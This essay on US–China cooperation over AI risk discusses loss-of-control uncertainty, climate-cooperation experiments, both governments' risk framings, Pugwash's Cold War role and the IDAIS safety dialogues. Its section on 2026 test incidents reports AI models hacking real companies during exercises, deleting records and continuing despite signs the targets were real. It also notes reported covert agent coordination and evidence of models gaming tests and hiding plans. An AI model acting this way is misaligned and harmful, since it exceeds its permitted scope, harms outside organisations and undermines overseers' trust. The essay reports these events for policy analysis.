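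Governments acted on acid rain and ozone depletion while scientists still disagreed about the amount of damage, but most scientists already accepted the mechanisms by which sulphur made rain acid and chlorine broke down ozone. The mechanism is also fairly clear for AI-assisted weapons, because someone could learn from a model how to carry out a step they could not otherwise manage. It is much less clear how people might lose control of an AI system.

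### What researchers disagree about

The most authoritative survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The report describes growing experimental evidence that models can tell tests from real use, or can cheat on tests and hide their plans to do so. But it finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether such behaviour would lead to a loss of control.

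*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a clear, common definition of "loss of control" in AI research and in other safety-critical industries and did not find one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored published studies on whether their tests measured what they were meant to and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. It rated the evidence for loss of control as weakly plausible, but attributed this to immature tests and warned against concluding that the risk is low.

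AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Most of the researchers invited did not reply, and skill at building AI does not guarantee skill at forecasting its effects, so the figures are better evidence of disagreement than of the actual risk.

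Waiting for agreement is also risky. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio warned that governments may lose their chance to act if they wait for clear evidence (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

### A game with a hidden tipping point

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that uncertainty about how much action is needed to prevent a disaster harms cooperation much more than uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten students try to avoid a shared disaster by contributing money. Groups cooperated well when they knew the threshold, the total they had to contribute, even if they did not know exactly how much the disaster would cost them. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the threshold.

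A second experiment, with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, shows how much uncertainty it takes (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*). Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, ten at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip anyone bought paid each player 5 cents. Each player also had a separate fund of €20, and lost €15 of it if the group bought too few chips.

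When the threshold was 150 chips, each of the ten players finished with €32.50 if they all bought 15 chips, and with €16 if nobody bought any. Before buying, they proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of individual amounts. Ten groups played each version of the game.

| Chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
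|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The collapse between the second row and the third follows from each player's incentives. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its buyer back 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a twentieth, which is worth 75 cents to the buyer. It is worth €7.50 to the group, but a selfish player won't buy it. If the range is only 10 chips, the same purchase is worth €1.50 to the buyer, provided the others do their share. The purchase is worth its cost to a selfish player only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In that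 case, as Barrett put it in an earlier theoretical paper, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because contributing is in each player's own interest.

More precise information about the threshold during the game helps cooperation a little. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played for ten rounds, with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning improved cooperation, and not reliably.

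Uncertainty about AI makes cooperation harder because it concerns where the danger begins. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that it is still difficult to say when a model becomes likely enough to undermine human control to justify compulsory precautions. If nobody knows whether the dangerous level is one generation of models away or five, neither country can tell whether its own restraint would make the difference.

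These games differ greatly from diplomacy. The students were anonymous, played for a few euros and could not punish anyone, whereas two governments can watch each other for years and retaliate. Each of two large countries also bears more of the harm from its own actions than one player in a group of ten. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, a review of such experiments, mentions one in which uncertainty increased cooperation when two groups faced each other. On the other hand, no player in the Magdeburg game gained from another's loss, and everyone knew that a tipping point existed and what range it lay in. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on such a range. The experiments make it plausible that when a danger is vague, countries make promises they do not keep, but they do not show how likely an agreement on AI is.

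Barrett and Dannenberg suggest replacing the natural penalty with an artificial one when the threshold is too uncertain. Their example is the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty.

### When nobody knows who will be hurt

Uncertainty can also make agreement easier. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people accept fair rules more readily when they cannot predict how the rules will affect them. The political scientist Oran Young soon applied the idea to international environmental agreements. Someone who does not know whether they will be the polluter or the victim has reason to choose a rule that treats both well.

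The duty to report nuclear accidents fits this argument. Suppose that a country loses 2 points by giving a warning, through embarrassment and lost business, and gains 5 by receiving one. If two countries are equally likely to have the next accident, each expects to gain 1.5 points from a duty to warn. If one of them expects to have 80% of the accidents, it expects to lose 0.6 points per accident and will probably refuse the duty. A country gains only if it expects to have fewer than about 71% of the accidents.

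In the dispute over acid rain, everyone knew who would be hurt. The wind over north-western Europe blows mostly from the south-west, so Norway could expect to receive sulphur from Britain but send very little back. Better measurements strengthened Norway's case, but they also made the cost of an agreement clearer to Britain.

Either country could plausibly have the next AI accident. American companies have the most capable models, but Chinese developers publish more of theirs and are only months behind. This uncertainty helps most in reaching agreement on a duty to warn or assist, though it may not last if one country pulls far ahead. It helps less with limits on development, because the leading country already knows it has more to give up. It doesn't help if one government expects no serious accidents, since that government would see no reason to accept even a small burden for protection.

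### What the two governments say they fear

The US administration seems to take some specific dangers of AI seriously while disliking safety as a general cause. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that June the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. But the renamed institute kept testing models for dangers to national security, and the executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking ability.

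Chinese documents mention loss of control more readily. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and added the danger that models might spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is only guidance, though, and China's binding rules still deal mainly with the content chatbots produce for the public.

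*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones to find out how much the two countries' concerns overlap. The documents include laws, draft laws, technical standards and company papers. The researchers read them in the original languages, extracted 430 passages about risks or ways to govern them, and judged how closely the two sides agreed on each subject.

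| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users know too little about how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| **Moderate** | Bias; systems nobody can explain; poor cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Outside audits; licensing; labelling AI content; testing models, including with simulated attacks |
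| **Weak** | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; legal liability |

The two countries' concerns overlap most on dangers that each can largely handle alone. An unreliable Chinese chatbot, for example, mostly harms Chinese users, and Beijing can deal with it without American help. On dangers that cross borders, the documents used similar words for somewhat different worries. Both countries mentioned chemical weapons, but a Chinese state think-tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while American officials asked how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already do. A 2024 version of one Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft left them out. The researchers found some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or escape human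 control, but much more in the American ones.

The comparison is also out of date, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch under President Biden, many of them from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and point to continuities between the two administrations. The two countries may since have partly switched places, with Beijing writing more about loss of control and Washington less. The study is good evidence that officials in both countries share enough vocabulary to start a conversation, but it does not show how likely either government thinks a disaster is.

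### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several American companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI was the first, disclosing on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another beforehand.

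The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google had a simpler cause. Irregular, an outside company that ran capture-the-flag exercises for the developers, had mistakenly left some of the exercises connected to the internet. In these exercises, testers give a model a fictional target and ask it to find a piece of information hidden in it. Anthropic described four cases in September. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported the others.

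| Model | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Continued, while writing that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise |
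| An unreleased Anthropic research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Stopped after concluding that they were real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Exploited a security flaw at another company | Meta was still investigating in August |
| Gemini (Google) | Entered three companies' systems by guessing passwords or finding them online | Stopped after detecting that the companies were real |

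Anthropic changed its explanation within two months. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

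Both sides of the dispute could use these facts. Someone worried about loss of control can point to models that attacked strangers and ignored evidence that they were doing so. A sceptic can answer that people had switched off the usual safeguards, asked the models to hack something and left them a way to reach outside systems. Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) included both views, quoting experts who suspected American companies of advertising their products' power and then calling for stronger safety rules.

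The incidents probably did more to win support for warnings than to settle how large the danger is. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), members of Congress demanded action, and in September the United States proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The timing suggests a connection between the incidents and the proposal, but the presidents were already due to meet that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

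Unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, these incidents were hard to notice even from the inside. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching its records, and its first search, which covered about 141,000 test transcripts, missed one. If a company with full access to the evidence can misjudge the cause, a first warning to Beijing may be wrong too, so an incident channel needs a way to send corrections.

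### A deal between a sceptic and a worrier

The payoff example shows what disagreement about the danger does to a race. As before, racing alone gains a country 10 points and costs its rival 10, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. Suppose one government, the sceptic, puts the risk at 5% if one country races and 8% if both do. The other, the worrier, puts it at 15% and 20%. Each sees a different game:

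| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptic holds back** | 0 | −15 |
| **Sceptic races** | 5 | −8 |
| **Worrier holds back** | 0 | −25 |
| **Worrier races** | −5 | −20 |

The sceptic does better by racing, whatever the worrier does. The worrier would hold back if the sceptic did, but it can see that the sceptic won't, so it races too. By their own estimates, the sceptic ends up with −8 and the worrier with −20, and both would prefer the 0 they would get by both holding back. Inspections alone would not achieve that, because the sceptic has a reason to cheat even if it fully trusts its rival. A penalty worth more than 5 points for racing alone would remove that reason. So would evidence that raised the sceptic's estimate of the risk from racing alone above 10%, even if the two governments still disagreed on the exact figure.

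Rivals can adopt smaller measures with less agreement about the danger. If a joint precaution cuts the risk in a race by a quarter, the sceptic thinks the risk falls from 8% to 6%, a drop of 2 percentage points. The worrier thinks it falls from 20% to 15%, a drop of 5. Both should accept the precaution if each considers its drawbacks less bad than a 2-point rise in risk. If each considers them as bad as a 3-point rise, the sceptic will refuse unless the worrier makes up the difference, much as richer members of the ozone treaty agreed in 1990 to help pay poorer members' costs.

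Warnings about incidents, common definitions and research into better tests should all be worthwhile under both estimates of the danger, because they require little. Cutting dangerous tests off from the internet should be worthwhile too. It takes some engineering time, but Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four of its incidents. A long pause in development is worthwhile under both estimates only if it binds both countries and the sceptic expects a penalty for breaking it.

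The two governments could also agree now on what they would do if the danger became clearer, as the ozone treaty's members did when they scheduled their reviews. Suppose they promise to pause if a certain warning sign appears, and each would lose 10 points by pausing. A sceptical government that sees only a 10% chance of the warning sign expects to lose 1 point by making the promise. The more worried government, which could not get a pause today, gets a commitment to one if the sign appears. Both governments would need to be able to recognise the trigger. "A model has copied itself to outside computers without instructions" would work better than "models have become dangerous", because the second would restart the argument just when they had to act.

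## How did the Pugwash scientists influence the two governments?

When two governments disagree about a danger, scientists on both sides can sometimes settle part of the disagreement. The best-known Cold War attempt was the Pugwash network. At its 1963 meeting, American scientists discussed locks for nuclear weapons with Soviet colleagues. Pugwash's admirers credit it with a part in two treaties, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences.

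### The conferences and the study group

In London in July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet. Two years later, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, who had a house there, paid for the meeting. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* lists seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one from China among the participants.

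*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the organisers ran the later conferences. Scientists came by invitation only, circulated their papers beforehand, and could not repeat outside the room who had said what. The organisers set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged banquets, concerts and walks on the beach. They liked to say that scientists shared a common language and could leave politics at home. Kraft and Sachse call this a myth, because delegates often argued along national lines, but think the myth helped to keep people coming when relations were bad.

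Western governments took more interest after the 1960 conference in Moscow and began to send people close to power, such as Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The Moscow conference also produced the idea of a smaller Soviet–American study group. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side, the Ford Foundation funded it, and the group first met in June 1964 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, concludes from archives that the scientists could not have had much effect on policy without small groups like this one.

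### From a conference to a leader's office

To change a government's policy through Pugwash, physicists who had built weapons or advised on them first had to meet often enough to trust one another. They then had to agree on a technical claim, such as how small an underground explosion a seismometer can detect, and take it home to someone who could act on it. An American might sit on the President's Science Advisory Committee or know someone in the administration. A Soviet scientist could go through the Academy of Sciences, whose heads knew the political leaders. Finally, the leaders had to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

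Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community. Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in it. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for testing those beliefs, and a policy they want adopted. This definition excludes industry lobbies, which lack shared standards of proof, and physicists in general, who lack a shared policy. Haas thought these communities mattered most when leaders were uncertain, because experts could then tell a government what was causing a problem and even what its own interests were.

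Nuclear strategy was uncertain in this way. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) points out that no one had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations about one depended on theories. A group of American strategists and scientists supplied those theories around 1960. They argued that enemies could make their arsenals less likely to start a war without giving them up. The US government adopted the idea, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the ABM Treaty put it into practice. In Adler's account, the epistemic community was mainly American, and Pugwash was a "switchboard" that connected it to the Soviet Union.

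### The test ban of 1963

Scientists first influenced the test ban by alarming the public. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, the British physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the US government had greatly understated the radioactivity such tests released. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling took two weeks to collect signatures against testing from 2,000 American scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

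Scientists also helped determine what the treaty covered. In the summer of 1958, experts sent by governments from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 land stations could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons. Within months, new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, but Soviet scientists disputed the data. According to the historian Barth, this disagreement is why the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could mostly detect from outside the other's territory. But the Geneva experts were official delegates, so this was not an achievement of Pugwash.

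Pugwash's own contribution was the "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would record earthquakes and explosions without foreign staff. American and Soviet scientists worked out the idea at a conference in 1962. British Pugwash (2025) says the meeting and the discussions after it influenced the treaty. The idea had reached the Soviet leadership by that December, when Premier Nikita Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such boxes on Soviet territory, along with two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections, and the talks stalled. The treaty the two leaders agreed on the following summer did not cover underground tests, so it used no black boxes.

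Other events may explain the treaty better. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders. From then until August 1963, the American magazine editor Norman Cousins served as a private messenger between them, and Kraft and Sachse mention him as another unofficial channel. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and had reason to improve relations with the West. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, so they had less to lose from a ban. President Eisenhower had proposed a partial ban in 1959, so that idea came from a government.

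In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) argues that scientists and other campaigners nevertheless influenced Soviet policy. According to a review in Physics Today, the book traces the development of Khrushchev's views on the test ban in extraordinary detail. The experience of Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, is evidence both for and against this view. In July 1961 Sakharov sent Khrushchev a note opposing new tests, and Khrushchev told him in front of colleagues to leave politics to the politicians. A year later Sakharov suggested to the minister in charge of the weapons programme that Moscow take up the partial ban. The minister liked the suggestion, and Sakharov later thought it had helped. By then Khrushchev's circumstances had changed more than Sakharov's advice had. Sakharov also gave this advice from inside the weapons programme and did not attend Pugwash.

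### The ABM Treaty of 1972

The case that Pugwash influenced the two governments is stronger on missile defence. In the early 1960s several American scientists concluded that defences would make both countries less safe. Interceptors would drive each side to build more missiles. They might also tempt a country to strike first in a crisis, because it would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation. In January 1964 the Americans took these arguments to a Pugwash conference at Udaipur in India.

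The study group returned to the subject in Moscow in December 1967. Seven Americans and ten Soviets took part, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records the talks. Doty said that each side overreacted to what the other might be building, so both spent more and ended up less secure. The Soviet radio engineer Aleksandr Shchukin asked whether defences had led to missiles with several warheads. The American George Rathjens said they had, and that the United States was building such missiles in response to Soviet interceptors. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked whether the United States would really accept the deep cuts Wiesner was describing, and called the Vietnam War a great gulf between the two sides.

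The Americans and Soviets persuaded each other. A Soviet historian, Vladimir Khvostov, was pleased that the Americans now wanted to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which Moscow had been proposing for years. Wiesner replied that the Americans had only begun to think about defences at Udaipur, and that they now agreed with the Soviet position. The two governments limited both kinds of weapon at the 1972 summit.

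Some of the participants soon had a direct part in policy. Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969, and Shchukin joined the official Soviet delegation to the arms talks. But it is hard to show that the scientists' arguments changed the Soviet decision. The table draws on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (Rani, 2022), which checks Evangelista's evidence step by step.

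| What must have happened | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Americans persuaded senior Soviet scientists | The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year | The main witnesses were two Americans; some Soviet citizens reached the same view by themselves |
| Soviet scientists told their leaders | They had the connections, and officials followed the talks | Almost no record survives of direct appeals |
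| The leaders understood the argument | Moscow began to use it in public and in private | Moscow may have adopted American language to make negotiation easier |
| The argument changed their decision | Some Soviet experts may still have believed in missile defence | The leaders may already have given up on it |

Several people who took part were sure that the scientists had influenced their governments. In *Arms Control Physics*, the American physicist von Hippel writes that Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet delegation, and the physicist Lev Artsimovich helped to persuade their government. Millionshchikov made a stronger claim in a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy, quoted in a presentation at the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. He listed six treaties that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including one on the seabed. But he chaired the Soviet Pugwash committee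 and had a strong interest in crediting Pugwash. Kubbig, who had no such interest, also credits Pugwash and the study group with a major part in a radical change in Moscow's position.

The strongest rival explanation is that the Soviet defences did not work. In May 1966 an American official judged that a "very small number of missiles" with decoys could probably overwhelm the system around Moscow. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that its designers had prepared the system for an attack by only six or seven missiles. If Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up little by accepting limits.

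Moscow had also heard the argument from American officials. On 16 January 1964, William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told the Soviet ambassador that both countries could do without a large defence system. Foster put the cost of one at $15–20 billion or more, according to the ambassador's memoirs (quoted in PIR Center, 2024). By 1972 leaders in both capitals had their own reasons to want a treaty. Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement, and, according to the National Security Archive, Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could help check the Soviet nuclear threat.

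Rani thinks Soviet leaders were about equally likely to have given up on missile defence or to still have hopes for it. If they had given up, they would probably have signed without the scientists' advice, but if they still had hopes, the advice may have been crucial. New documents may not settle the question. By 1994 Evangelista had already found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped, according to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

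### Chosen by one government, distrusted by the other

The Soviet state chose its delegates for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. It also decided whether they could hold a meeting. According to an intelligence report in the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), Millionshchikov tried to arrange the Moscow talks in late 1966 but could not get permission, which he blamed on the Vietnam War. Approval came "from the top" nearly a year later. During the talks, men from the General Staff, the KGB and the commission that ran the arms industry sat at the back of the room.

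The Soviet government's supervision limited its scientists' freedom but made them more useful, because the government wanted to know what they had heard. Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". In a centralised state, scientists trusted by the leaders could reach them more easily than Western scientists could reach a president, although Western scientists were freer to criticise. Even so, Soviet scientists told the Americans that their main opponent was the Soviet military, which Premier Kosygin always seemed to listen to.

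Western governments suspected that Moscow was using Pugwash for propaganda. The American scientists eventually refused Eaton's money because he was a friend of Khrushchev and publicly praised cooperation with the Soviet Union. When the invitation to Moscow arrived in 1967, the National Security Council noted that it might be "a fishing expedition". Washington still found the trip useful. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), American officials met the scientists before they left, and most of the group thought the best result would be bringing Moscow to official talks.

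Scientists' access to government also depended on who was in power. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some of its members had opposed projects he supported. In 1983 President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme, which many physicists thought could not work. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes how a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists a few months later, recalling that American physicists had once persuaded senior Soviet physicists that such defences were futile. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, leaders of that group became his advisers, while their American friends still had little influence on Reagan.

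Pugwash also included few people then working in weapons laboratories. American and Soviet laboratory staff had little direct contact until the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988. Retired weapons designers and university physicists could explain why defences were dangerous or describe the idea of a coded lock, but they could not work together on the inside of a warhead.

### What the influence rested on

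Prestige helped the scientists get a hearing, but access to leaders mattered more. Millionshchikov was vice-president of the Soviet Academy, and Wiesner had worked in Kennedy's White House. Rani suspects that unofficial talks have much less effect when the participants lack such connections. A government that was already half persuaded also helped. Kubbig thinks Pugwash succeeded partly because it raised missile defence just as the subject was becoming important.

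The scientists also had technical knowledge that governments needed. In 1958 diplomats could not work out for themselves how small an explosion a seismometer could detect. By 1967 this advantage had shrunk. The Pentagon had its own experts on missile defence, and Defense Secretary McNamara had already made much the same argument against it to Kosygin as the scientists were making. But Soviet physicists still had more reason to believe an American scientist they had known for years than to believe McNamara.

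Finally, the scientists had little to gain commercially from what they discussed. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel recalls that the chairman and deputy chairman of the Soviet group that wrote in 1983 both worked on nuclear fusion. He thinks this was not a coincidence. Fusion was the most open field of physics because nobody expected to make money from it soon, so researchers in different countries had reason to share their results and had come to know one another. Artsimovich, who took part in the 1967 talks, ran the Soviet fusion programme. The others in the Moscow talks worked for universities, academies, research institutes or the state, and none of them were competing with the other side for customers.

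## Can American and Chinese AI researchers play the part that Pugwash played?

American and Chinese AI researchers have much more contact with each other than American and Soviet physicists had. Pugwash delegates often waited months to continue a conversation. A Chinese AI researcher can read an American paper on the day it appears, run its code and email the authors, one of whom may be a former classmate. But Pugwash's admirers credit it with changing what governments did, and frequent contact between scientists does not guarantee that.

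### How closely they work together

Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers in the United States and China collaborate on AI more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. It was still the main source in 2022, the last year in their count, but most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

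Newer figures for AI as a whole suggest that joint work has stopped growing quickly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that the number of joint US–China papers grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but by only 2.1% in 2021. It also links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less US–China collaboration. Wired magazine found that joint papers made up about 3% of the total at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, in both 2024 and 2025.

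A fall in the share of China's papers written with foreigners does not always mean less cooperation. If Chinese scientists write 30 of 100 papers with foreigners one year and 40 of 200 a few years later, the share drops from 30% to 20% although they are cooperating more. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that the international share of China's papers fell in all 20 fields it examined between 2018 and 2022, including by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security policy were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology, so much of the decline probably reflects the growth of research inside China. But a 2025 study by Geng, Wu and Chen, cited in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), found that the China Initiative substantially reduced joint papers. The initiative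 was a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to charges against a number of academics.

Many of the closest ties between American and Chinese AI researchers come from people who moved from one country to the other. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment later traced 100 top Chinese researchers who were working in America in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. The next generation may have fewer of these ties. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25. More than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's best-known papers had never studied or worked abroad.

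Company laboratories also used to connect American and Chinese researchers. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of papers at leading conferences, ranks Microsoft Research Asia first among companies with 612 papers, ahead of Alibaba with 544. Such laboratories have become harder to run. In 2024 Microsoft asked several hundred of its AI and cloud computing staff in China to consider moving abroad, and in 2025 Amazon closed its AI laboratory in Shanghai.

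### What gets in the way

American universities expect their researchers to check foreign partners before starting work. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual questions: whether someone could misuse the results, whether the partner has military links or belongs to an institution on a sanctions list, and whether the work involves anything under export control. These checks don't forbid writing a safety paper with someone at Tsinghua University, but a cautious researcher may decide it is not worth the trouble. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, but narrowed it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies.

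Visas are a less predictable obstacle. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. NeurIPS met in San Diego that December and opened a second site in Mexico City, partly for people who could not get American visas.

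China restricts travel too. In early 2025 the authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and told those who went anyway to report their plans before the trip and their discussions after it. The Soviet Union treated its Pugwash delegates in much the same way. The Chinese government seems to fear that its experts will reveal secrets or that American officials will detain them.

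Both governments have some reason for suspicion. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets to benefit Chinese companies. Cases like this also cast suspicion on innocent Chinese-born researchers, who are best able to explain each country to the other.

These restrictions do little to stop published ideas from spreading. They do more harm to the private conversations in which researchers learn whom to trust, which were the main thing Pugwash offered.

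### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest imitation of Pugwash is a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the comparison directly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. All four signed every IDAIS statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, signed the last three.

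The table draws on the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

| Meeting | What the statement asked for | AI developers with staff among the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and regulation; a third of AI research budgets for safety | No major developer |
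| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their developers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks | Zhipu, ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states; evidence of safety from developers; research on verification | Anthropic, Zhipu |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring; limits that outsiders can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start | Anthropic, StepFun |

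The requests became more specific over time. The Venice statement, as reprinted in Noema, asks developers to show their own government that a model will not cross the limits set in Beijing, and suggests that countries could deny market access to those that break common standards. Participants at the Shanghai meeting focused on one danger, AI systems that deceive the people supervising them, and cited examples from existing models.

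After signing in Beijing, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who, according to the organisers, "expressed enthusiasm". They met senior officials again in Shanghai, along with executives of Chinese technology companies. In Venice they met policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the four meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers' accounts mention no meeting with senior American officials. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has made the proposed limits binding.

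### Other unofficial talks

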